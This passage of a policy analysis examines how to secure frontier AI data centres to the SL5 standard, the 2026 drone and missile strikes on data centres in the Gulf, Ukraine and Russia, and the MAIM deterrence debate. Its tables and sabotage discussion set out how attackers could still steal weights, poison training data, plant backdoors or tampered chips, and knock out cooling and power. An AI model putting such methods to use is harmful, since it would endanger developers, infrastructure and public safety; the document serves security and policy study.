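American developers also plan to operate data centres overseas. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a 1-gigawatt section of it. Thiergart and colleagues do not account for foreign locations. A data centre in the Gulf could probably comply with the rules on walls, alarms and cables, though the SCIF manual's requirements are stricter abroad.

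Government help is much harder to reproduce at a data centre abroad. American investigators have less access to the records of local technicians. The host state controls the police, visas, customs inspections and usually the electricity, and its officials could demand entry. The US government normally puts its secure rooms abroad in embassies or on military bases, where agreements limit the host's access, but a commercial campus has no such protection. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow "data embassies", data centres on its soil under another country's law. Such a law might block a Saudi court order, but it would not protect against Saudi spies. A Gulf site is also within range of Iranian missiles and drones.

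A developer can avoid much of this by keeping its most valuable weights at home and running less sensitive models abroad. Serving its best model from the Gulf is a problem because a thief needs only one copy. Until someone builds the sealed devices that RAND recommends for production copies, hosting the weights there would probably mean giving up SL5 for that model.

### The case against a larger state role

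Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's estimate would be a large public expense but a modest addition to private spending. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, so $30 billion would add a tenth. They propose that investors pay for AI development in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security and oversight. Nevo justifies public money on the grounds that a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not. The pilots he proposes would also give Congress some evidence before it paid for a full-scale site.

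Lost speed is a more serious problem. Harris and Harris concede that cumbersome security could cost the United States its lead as surely as theft could, and they want the government to help pay for tools that make secure research less tedious. Nevo replies that developing SL5 technology does not oblige anyone to use it, so it need not slow AI progress. That holds for research on tamper-resistant hardware, but less well for people and buildings, because investigators need time to clear staff and buildings take years to construct. Once a company does switch to SL5, its staff still face the daily inconvenience.

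State involvement could also concentrate power. If the government owned the only sites secure enough for the most capable models, it would decide who could enter and which companies could work there. To guard against abuse of power, Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve major decisions, direct contact between overseers and researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and the power to halt the project if oversight fails. But they also say that security requires the group in control to stay small, which means fewer people able to notice abuse and object to it.

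Private control could also leave a few executives with extraordinary power and little supervision. This is a fair objection to leaving everything to the companies, but a weaker defence of state ownership, because a government already has police, courts and an army, and AI would add to those powers. Oversight rules would also depend on a government with an interest in relaxing them. Vetting, warnings and inspections pose less of this danger. An agency that inspects a private data centre can delay it or report its failings, but the company still holds the weights.

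Military involvement could also make rivals more hostile. Harris and Harris argue that security alone cannot protect a national project and that it needs offensive operations against rival AI programmes from its first day. They admit that this risks escalation, but reply that developing such powerful AI would probably provoke retaliation anyway. That does not justify a further provocation, and a rival that might have tolerated a well-protected company could react differently to a state project that was sabotaging the rival's AI programme. SL5 does not require such operations; Thiergart and colleagues ask for none, and Nevo confines state hackers to testing American systems.

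## Bombs, missiles and drones against a top-level facility

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project, rather than copy its model, can attack the data centre from the air. Destroying a site that met the whole SL5 benchmark would not be a failure under RAND's definition of SL5, which concerns theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would have to count it as a failure because their objectives include availability, even though the developer would not have broken any of their rules.

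### What the SL5 measures do in an explosion

Most SL5 measures make no difference to a missile, and several that frustrate thieves would make a strike more damaging.

| SL5 measure | Effect on a thief | Effect in an attack from the air |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network connection | Prevents remote copying | None |
| Cap on data leaving a weight enclave | Slows copying | Prevents staff from sending the weights to safety over the network |
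| Unbroken shell without windows | Makes covert entry difficult | No flying glass, but the walls need not resist blast |
| Radio shielding and metal cabinets | Block leaking signals | May stop small debris, though the rules set no blast rating |
| Alarms and a five-minute response | Bring guards while the thief is still inside | Guards arrive after the explosion |
| No way to recover a lost key | Leaves no spare key to steal | Makes surviving copies unreadable if the keys burn |
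| Few copies of the weights | Gives a thief fewer targets | Makes it likelier that one strike destroys the last copy |
| Each enclave in a single facility | Leaves no fast long-distance link to tap | Puts all the chips training a model within reach of one strike |

The cap on outgoing data would stop a developer from sending its newest model to another city if it had an hour's warning of an attack. Under the cap that RAND suggests for SL4, 5 per cent of the model's size a year, the developer could send less than 6 megabytes of a 1-terabyte model in that hour. Staff could instead drive away with an encrypted disk, if somebody had prepared one.

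The rule about keys has a similar effect. A developer can keep an encrypted backup elsewhere, but the backup is useless if the only keys are destroyed with the main facility. A second secure site with its own keys and its own copy of the weights would solve this, though like any spare copy it would give spies another target.

A strike could also help a thief by breaking walls and alarms and bringing in firefighters, engineers and salvage crews who have no clearance. The escort rule of Thiergart and colleagues has no exception for them, or for guards answering an alarm. The NIST catalogue text in the draft does include guidance for organisations to consider the risk of two-person approval when public safety calls for an immediate response. Encryption would still protect the disks, and memory chips lose their contents soon after the power fails, so a spy among the rescuers would find mostly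 unreadable hardware.

Two of the draft's open questions come closest to the problem of surviving damage. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how separate the Red Zones' power, cooling and fire suppression should be. They also ask what spare capacity a network needs if its encryption devices "fail closed", which means they block all traffic when they break instead of letting it through unprotected. Failing closed is the right choice against a spy, but damage to one small device can then cut off a site.

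### Why a large data centre is hard to protect

According to Mint's *Decoded*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reasons that data centres are vulnerable because they cannot move and need steady electricity, cooling and fast communications. A conventional data centre can cover about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), and those for advanced AI can be much larger. Damage to the power distribution or the cooling can disable a site even if every server is intact. Martin's article for the Council, *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, attributes the vulnerability to the physical nature of the buildings, though he thinks governments and companies can reduce it.

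An attacker can succeed by destroying the chips, which costs the owner billions of dollars of equipment, or by cutting off their power or cooling, which only stops them from working. Densely packed AI chips would overheat within minutes without cooling, so they shut themselves down. The owner can restart them after repairing the power or cooling equipment, but some of its parts take years to replace.

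Cooling is the hardest part of a data centre to hide or bury, because cooling towers, fans and radiators work only in contact with the outside air or a large body of water. A site with 300 megawatts of servers could store its heat for a while in an underground reservoir. If the water warmed by 20 degrees Celsius, each hour of operation would need about 13,000 cubic metres, or five Olympic swimming pools, and a full day would need more than 120.

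Backup power has the same problem of scale. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running the servers for a day would take 1.8 million litres, or about 50 tanker lorries, not counting the fuel needed for cooling. A site can store enough for a few days, but after that it depends on roads and suppliers.

Secrecy offers little protection. Commercial satellites photograph the whole planet, and a site this large can be recognised by its roofs, power lines and heat. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the site of Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi data centre planned for OpenAI, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been publicly known, and two people confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times).

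### Confirmed attacks

Until 2026 the danger to data centres was mostly theoretical. In early March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones and missiles began to hit Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Reuters described the strike in the Emirates as the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

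In mid-September Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres, and in October Ukraine struck Russian ones. The owners have confirmed less than the attackers claim.

| Date in 2026 | Site | What the owner has said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | AWS, United Arab Emirates | Two direct hits; permanent loss of data held only in one of three zones | When full service will return |
| March and April | AWS, Bahrain | Damage across several zones; permanent loss of data held only in the region | Whether and when AWS will reopen it |
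| 23 September | MiroHost, Kyiv | A Russian attack wrecked the data centre | The scale of the equipment losses |
| October | Yandex, three sites in Russia | Power problems at its cloud service after one reported strike | Whether its supercomputers survived |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo, Russia | An attack took place; all services are running normally | Whether any equipment was damaged |

AWS, which has given the fullest account, reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), a second group of data centres in Bahrain was disrupted in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one zone in the Emirates.

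Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others working. This design protects against independent accidents, but an enemy can choose to hit several zones. The damage in Bahrain crossed several zones, and The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying it "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

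The evidence from Russia is weaker. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports a claim by Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, that its drones disabled several modules of a Yandex data centre with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Fire Point has an obvious interest in making this claim. It also called the site Yandex's largest, although Yandex says its largest is at Sasovo. After a reported strike there, Yandex acknowledged an "incident" with its power supply and told customers to move some services but did not name a cause, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

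The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank, the bank that is its main AI rival, has said whether the strikes damaged any supercomputers. Some commentators thought Sberbank's normal service showed that it protected its sites better, according to the Reuters report *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, published by KSL. That inference is weak because Sberbank's Balakovo site was still under construction, with its planned supercomputer not due to start until 2027, so a strike there would probably have disrupted few services.

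Moving computing elsewhere has so far helped more than physical barriers. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a *Scientific American* article in Ukrainian translation, reports that MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. When it lost its Kyiv building, only about one customer in 20 was affected. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, finds the same pattern at the national level. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while sanctions and digital sovereignty policy concentrated Russia's at home. DIESL concludes that Russia is more exposed, and reports that the Yandex outages affected taxi apps, airport websites and glucose monitors.

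An SL5 developer's position would be closer to Russia's than to Ukraine's. Its security depends on keeping the weights in few places and out of other people's data centres, so it could not rent emergency capacity from an ordinary cloud provider without giving up SL5. None of the damaged sites is known to have met anything like SL5, but the SL5 measures would not have kept the drones away.

### What it would take to withstand bombardment

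The protection a facility needs depends on the weapon. Long-range attack drones such as Iran's Shahed-136 usually carry around 50 kilograms of explosive, while many ballistic missiles carry 500 kilograms or more. The heaviest penetrating bombs weigh several tonnes and burrow into the ground before they explode.

Distance is the simplest protection. The distance at which an explosion produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, so ten times the explosive only about doubles that distance. A 500-kilogram warhead produces the same peak pressure at 215 metres as a 50-kilogram one does at 100 metres. One drone is unlikely to disable two cooling plants a few hundred metres apart, though an attacker can send two drones. Spacing the plants out takes more land and longer pipes and cables.

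| Measure | What it helps against | Time | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens and nets around outdoor equipment | Small drones and fragments | Weeks to months | Cheap beside the equipment they protect |
| Thick reinforced concrete | Drones and near misses by larger weapons | Has to be in the design of a new building | Heavier walls, roofs and foundations throughout |
| Duplicate power and cooling, well apart | Damage to any one plant | Two to four years for large transformers at recent lead times | Up to double the cost of the plant |
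| Burial in rock | Nearly all non-nuclear weapons, if deep enough | About five years for past sites of a few acres | Tunnels for the servers, plus protected routes for heat and power |
| Air defence | Drones and missiles, until the interceptors run out | Years to obtain equipment and train crews | About $1 billion for one Patriot battery with its missiles |

Any operator can use the cheapest defences. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hang nets to obstruct reconnaissance from the air. These measures might have limited the damage from a near miss like the one in Bahrain, but would do little against a ballistic missile.

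Burying a facility protects it most thoroughly but takes the longest. American engineers began excavating the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado in 1961, and it entered service in 1966. It lies under about 600 metres of granite, covers about five acres, and has generators for roughly 10 megawatts. A 300-megawatt data centre in a mountain would need cooling for about 30 times that output. Developers now build large data centres above ground in one to three years, so a developer that built inside a mountain could still be waiting to install its first chips when its rivals had already replaced theirs.

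The Emirates are considering nearly all of these options. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which includes Stargate UAE. The campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground, instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors and jamming equipment.

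These sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Two of the sources said the first phase will go ahead with modifications against air attack, while later phases will move elsewhere. This suggests that officials find it easier to relocate unbuilt facilities than to harden an existing one.

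That kind of dispersal suits a cloud business that serves many customers, but not a developer training its largest model under the draft standard's single-facility rule. Such a developer can harden its site, leave it undefended, or seek a change to the rule.

### Fordow as a measure of depth

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant shows how much depth can protect a facility. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, and outside analysts usually estimate that its halls are 80 to 90 metres below the surface. Western governments revealed it in 2009, and it began enriching uranium in late 2011, about five years after construction started.

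On 22 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers attacked Fordow and a second plant at Natanz. They dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, each weighing about 13,600 kilograms, and 12 of them fell on Fordow. The US Air Force has said that the GBU-57 can reach a depth of about 60 metres, so a single bomb could not be expected to reach Fordow's halls. Israel had already spent more than a week weakening Iran's air defences.

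The extent of the damage is disputed. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back by months. The CIA's director then said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran's foreign minister acknowledged serious damage at Fordow. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, judged that the centrifuges there were no longer working, but his inspectors had not been inside. Most of these estimates concern the whole programme, so they are weak evidence about the condition of the halls.

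Fordow's depth greatly reduced the number of states that could attack it, though it did not make the site safe. No rival of the United States is known to have both a conventional bomb as large as those used on Fordow and an aircraft able to carry it over American territory. The chips in a data centre 80 metres down would probably survive any non-nuclear attack such a rival could launch today. The rival could build a heavier weapon later, but that would also take years.

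The comparison with Fordow has two weaknesses. Servers tolerate shock and sudden power loss better than centrifuges, which spin so fast that either can wreck them even if the roof holds. But Fordow's few thousand centrifuges needed a tiny fraction of the electricity that a large AI data centre uses. A data centre buried at Fordow's depth would still have most of its cooling equipment on the surface, and a strike on that equipment would shut down the chips without damaging them.

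### Who may shoot down a drone or missile

In the United States, the owner of a data centre may watch for drones but generally may not stop them. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Jamming a drone's radio link breaks communications law. Detection equipment that intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretapping laws, though radar and cameras do not raise that problem.

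Congress has made exceptions that let the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice Departments disable drones that threaten certain sites and operations. The Energy Department's power grew out of the need to protect nuclear weapons material. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 extended some of these powers to state and local police who complete federal training, but not to private guards. A company could ask trained police to post a unit at its site, though the police would decide whether to send one.

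Jamming is also becoming less effective. Stokel-Walker notes that some newer drones transmit no radio control signals because they navigate by themselves or trail an optical fibre. Defenders need something that physically hits these drones.

Only the armed forces provide missile defence. Federal law makes it a crime to possess an anti-aircraft missile system without government authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, monitors the continent's airspace and can send up fighters. Ground-based missiles guard the area around Washington, and 44 interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles, not a large Russian or Chinese attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, and that May he put its cost at $175 billion. If it works, it might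 also protect data centres.

Distance gives some protection in the meantime. A Shahed launched from Iran can reach Abu Dhabi but not Texas. In June 2025, however, Ukraine hit bombers at Russian airfields thousands of kilometres from the front with small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia by lorry. National air defences have little time to respond to an attack that starts close to the site, so defence depends mostly on the people there, and at a private data centre they have no authority to fire.

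Russia's digital ministry said in October 2026 that it was discussing the protection of data centres with the military. A decree President Putin issued in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. An American company might also have to accept conditions in return for interceptors from its government.

### Would a military base shield the site?

The frameworks' omission of such attacks would matter less if the most important data centres stood on military bases, where the armed forces would give them some protection. The Defense Department has more freedom to act against drones at its own installations than anyone has at a private site. An attack on a base is also an attack on the armed forces, so a rival would expect a military response.

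Iran's attack on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, on 23 June 2025 is good evidence for the objection. By American accounts, Patriot crews intercepted 13 of the 14 missiles, and the other destroyed a dome housing communications equipment at the base. However, Iran had given notice of the attack, so the defenders had time to prepare. A data centre would also cope badly with any missile that got through. If each missile independently had the same 13-in-14 chance of being stopped, ten missiles would have a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

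Most bases inside the United States have nothing like Al Udeid's defences. For 17 nights in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to some of the country's most advanced fighters, and the military did not bring them down. Officials worried about endangering people below and about whether they had the legal authority to act. Congress has since widened that authority, but leasing space on a base does not entitle a tenant to a Patriot battery, and the army has too few to give one to every tenant.

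Being near a base or other military target can also put a data centre at risk in a war that has nothing to do with AI. The Stargate UAE site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. The Yandex data centre at Sasovo is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent could not establish which of the two the drones were meant to hit.

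Building on a military base in the United States would therefore help protect a developer's facility against trespassers and small drones. Its protection against missiles would depend on which air-defence batteries the armed forces station there, and commanders can move those to another theatre at short notice, as they did repeatedly with Patriots in 2025.

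## Whether the remaining exposure gives a rival a usable threat

A rival state that can destroy a data centre may gain more by threatening to do so than by attacking. If the owner slows its AI work or admits inspectors to avoid a strike, the rival gets what it wanted without a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the leading states rely on threats of this kind. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

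### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument concerns superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might use it to find its rivals' hidden submarines and missile launchers, or to build a working missile shield, and so escape nuclear retaliation. A state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Either risk gives its rivals reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

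Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so any state that tries to dominate through AI must expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. They claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers and that states should work to preserve it.

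A state can escalate in steps, starting with spying on its rival's AI projects. Next, insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The developer may never learn why, because training results are hard to predict even without interference. If covert sabotage fails, the state can launch open cyberattacks that delete code or shut down the cooling or a nearby power plant. After that come physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. The last step is wider conflict, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

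One proposal is to build large AI data centres in remote places, just as the superpowers kept missile silos away from big cities, so that fewer people would die in a strike. This would protect the neighbours but not the chips. It may make the chips less safe, because an attacker who expects few civilian deaths has one less reason to hold back. The proposal also fits badly with the federal offers of land on Air Force bases, where an attack on a data centre would be an attack on the armed forces too.

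Hendrycks and colleagues argue against fortifying data centres. They say that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Enlarging a buried site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and insiders could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage it during the long construction. They recommend that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because even a rumour of an invulnerable site could frighten a rival into acting early.

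They do want developers to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists, and from insiders who might publish a model on principle, since nobody can recall published weights. But they call security against a superpower "implausible". They say it would take years of extreme effort, drive out the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend, and require the remaining researchers to move somewhere isolated. They sort policies into low, medium and high control and recommend the medium option throughout. Security against the "top-priority programs of the most capable nation-states", which amounts to SL5, falls under high control.

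### Which steps SL5 blocks

The MAIM ladder puts weight theft on the same step as covert sabotage. Theft does not stop the owner's project, but it narrows the lead that alarmed the rival. SL5 is meant to prevent theft, so it would remove one of the rival's quieter options, and several of its measures would also hinder others.

| Step | SL5 measures in the way | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
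| Spying | Isolated network, no wireless devices in Red Zones, staff vetting | Watch the site from space, estimate its power use, befriend staff at home |
| Stealing weights | Caps on outgoing data, encryption, two-person rule | Recruit several trusted people at once |
| Covert sabotage | Signed code only, screened data, inspected parts | Plant flaws that pass the screening |
| Open cyberattack | No outside connection to the servers | Attack the electricity grid, or cooling controls that are outside the isolated network |
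| Sabotage of outdoor equipment | Any fences and guards around the site | Damage transformers, cables or cooling towers |
| Missile or drone strike | None | Destroy the site or its power and cooling |

Many defenses against thieves also stop saboteurs, because both need a way in. Allowing only tested and signed code to run in a weight enclave blocks programs that would copy the weights as well as programs that would corrupt them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. Neither flaw would help a spy much inside a Red Zone, where phones are banned and the computers cannot reach the internet.

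Training data is the weakest point because it has to come from outside the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues require all of it to wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until automated screening clears it. People then review the flagged items, or a sample of them. But Thiergart and colleagues concede in the draft that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that finding hidden attacks in data is still an open research problem.

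Tampered hardware could also slip through, because the draft asks developers to test only a sample of their AI chips before accepting them. If a saboteur had altered one chip in 100 and the developer tested 100 at random, it would miss every altered chip more than a third of the time, even with a perfect test. Testing 500 would cut that chance to under 1 per cent, with little effort for a site that has hundreds of thousands of chips. A flaw that no test looks for would be harder to catch.

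A rival might also gain something by bluffing. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that China could falsely claim to have planted a back door in an American model. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military work. SL5 would make the claim less believable, but a developer could not disprove it while detectors remain this poor.

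Delaney also lists attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues leave off their ladder. A state could covertly hire criminals in the target country to cut fibre-optic cables, damage a grid connection or blow up a data centre. Outside the Red Zone, only the site's fences and guards protect against such sabotage, and a substation miles away may have neither. Under SL5, a rival therefore still has one fairly covert option as well as the overt ones.

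The most drastic attack on his list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage the grid and electronics over a wide area. SL5 happens to offer some protection, because the metal cabinets that keep signals from leaking out would also keep out much of the pulse. The specification named in the draft requires cabinets that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, while the American military standard for ground facilities that must survive such a pulse requires about 80. The chips might well survive if filters protected the cables entering each cabinet, but they would have no electricity, because nothing in the draft protects the grid.

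### The case for leaving a site easier to attack

Delaney draws a conclusion from MAIM that directly opposes the SL5 Task Force. He suggests that anyone who prefers a standoff to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue level 5, because without it rival states could see into each other's projects and disrupt them by cyberattack, and would be less likely to resort to missiles. He does not say that he shares this preference.

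The reasoning is sound but limited. Suppose a government believes that a foreign developer is months away from a decisive breakthrough. If the developer is at SL3, the government's spies can probably steal the model or spoil its training. If the developer is at SL5, both are likely to fail, and the government has to choose between waiting and attacking openly. Many governments would wait. A government that attacked would skip the early steps, which Delaney expects to show each side the other's limits and leave time to negotiate.

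Secrecy adds to the danger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everyone recognises as the moment to respond. A developer can advance in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. A reply posted under the article on behalf of the MAIM paper's authors suggests one recognisable line, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The reply adds that this would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

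However, Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard largely for developers nearing this point. A rival that saw a company move its best model off the public internet and into a shielded, isolated site could reasonably conclude that the company was about to reach that point, and the rival would have lost most of its ways to check.

Leaving security weak enough for a rival to break in has worse problems, though. A state that can break in to look can also steal the model and use it however it likes. A developer cannot build a weakness that only cautious governments can exploit. SL4 comes closest on RAND's scale, but it would leave an opening for a rival that badly wanted the model as well as for one that was truly alarmed.

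Inspection is a better way to let a rival see what a project is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement. This would be fairly compatible with SL5's limits on outgoing data, since a verdict takes up a few bytes. The rival would have difficulty trusting the verdict, though, because the host would control everything the inspector saw and could practise deceiving it beforehand if it had a copy. Both states would also have to agree on the inspections before a crisis, when neither felt much pressure to accept them.

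### Would a rival carry out the threat?

Mutual assured destruction depended on both sides knowing that a nuclear launch would be visible and easy to trace, that enough weapons would survive to strike back, and that retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of these conditions. Outsiders may not know how capable a rival's AI is, sabotage might fail, and a developer can rebuild a data centre or train somewhere else. Governments do not yet behave as if the standoff existed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary because AI hardware and algorithms keep improving.

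Their most serious objection is that the owner can deter the attacker. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile fired at an American data centre would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might decide that living under American dominance was less risky than nuclear war.

Another defender of the proposal, also writing under the article, agrees that limited visibility and doubts about success make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but sees no problem under current conditions of "terrible security and few frontier datacenters". They dispute the point about tracing attacks, since MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI systems, and a strike on a building is easy to trace. This is a good answer for strikes, but for quieter attacks the defence of MAIM depends on poor security, which SL5 would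 end.

The historical record is mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and North Korea built its bomb without being attacked. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Wildeford and Delaney also wrote that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. That claim has held up less well, since Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex come closest to the case Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, because they hit the main computing sites of an AI company in a nuclear-armed state. But Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting for more than four years, so the strikes did not risk starting a war.

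China would also find it hard to deliver a limited strike. In 2023 the Pentagon reported that China might be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, which suggests that the ones it had then were nuclear. American radar cannot tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one in flight, so Beijing would have about half an hour to persuade Washington that a missile headed for Texas was conventional. Smuggled drones would avoid that problem, but they need agents in the country and can do less damage.

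A threat can have some effect without being certain. Delaney points out that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would be bolder if it knew that none would. He thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack a foreign AI project, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking China as the attacker.

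| Claim | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70 per cent |
| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60 per cent |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60 per cent |
| All three | About 25 per cent |

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and multiplying them mainly shows how quickly a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely. SL5 would raise the first estimate, because a China that could no longer steal American models would have more to fear. It would lower the second, because a six-month delay would be harder to bring about quietly. If SL5 moved them to, say, 80 and 50 per cent, the product of all the estimates would be 24 per cent, almost unchanged, but attacks with explosives would make up more of it.

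The owner can also counter the threat directly. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its sites and hides its AI progress. The second defender of MAIM calls a pledge of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and thinks it is plausible but destabilising. SL5 would provide the secrecy in this strategy, and the armed forces would have to provide the rest.

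A rival could therefore carry out a peacetime strike on an SL5 site, but its threat to do so is hard to believe. The threat becomes easier to believe if the two states are already fighting, such as over Taiwan, or if the rival's leaders are convinced they are about to lose everything. Even then, they would have to think a strike would gain them enough time to be worth the consequences.

### How much time a strike would buy

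A 2026 quantitative model estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. It starts from the amount of "effective" computing that a given milestone should need. Effective computing grows when chips or algorithms improve. For example, an algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the calculation doubles the effective power of every chip.

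The other inputs are a forecast of the world's supply of AI chips, data on existing computer clusters, and an estimate of how extra computing speeds up the search for better algorithms. The model assumes that the United States will have closed off part of China's access to foreign chips, so China's share of the world's AI computing falls from about 14 per cent at the start to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. The model then removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches the milestone.

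| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centres | 50 to 90 per cent of the country's AI chips, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against suppliers | The few factories that make and package leading chips | Longest delay nearly ten times as great, but small if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | Little more delay at best, but still useful later on |
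| Maximal | 90 per cent of existing chips, then 90 per cent of new ones every month | Much longer delay |

A country that lost 90 per cent of its chips in one attack would recover quickly if its stock had been doubling every year and builders kept to their schedule. New deliveries would restore the old total in about 11 months. The country would reach twice the old total six months late, and four times the old total only three and a half months late. But if the attacker also destroyed 90 per cent of every new delivery, the country would never have more than a tenth of the chips it had planned, and at this rate of growth it would always be 3.3 years behind.

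Better algorithms make up for some of the loss, and an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years in any of the scenarios. The modeller suggests thinking of such attacks as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they want it to last until states can develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. The attacker would have only a few years to negotiate that arrangement with the country it had just bombed.

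The attack would also have to hit several dozen targets, by the modeller's conservative estimate, and disabling a single site's halls or grid connection might take several hits. Destroying chip factories works best early, before anyone has strong evidence that the AI is dangerous, because by the time that evidence exists the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

In the model, a government can also respond to an attack by giving its leading developer nine-tenths of the surviving chips, and of all later ones, for research. This nearly cancels out a medium attack. If the developer had a quarter of the country's chips beforehand, an attacker would have to destroy 72 per cent of the national total before the developer was any worse off. An attack on the chip factories alone could leave the developer with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

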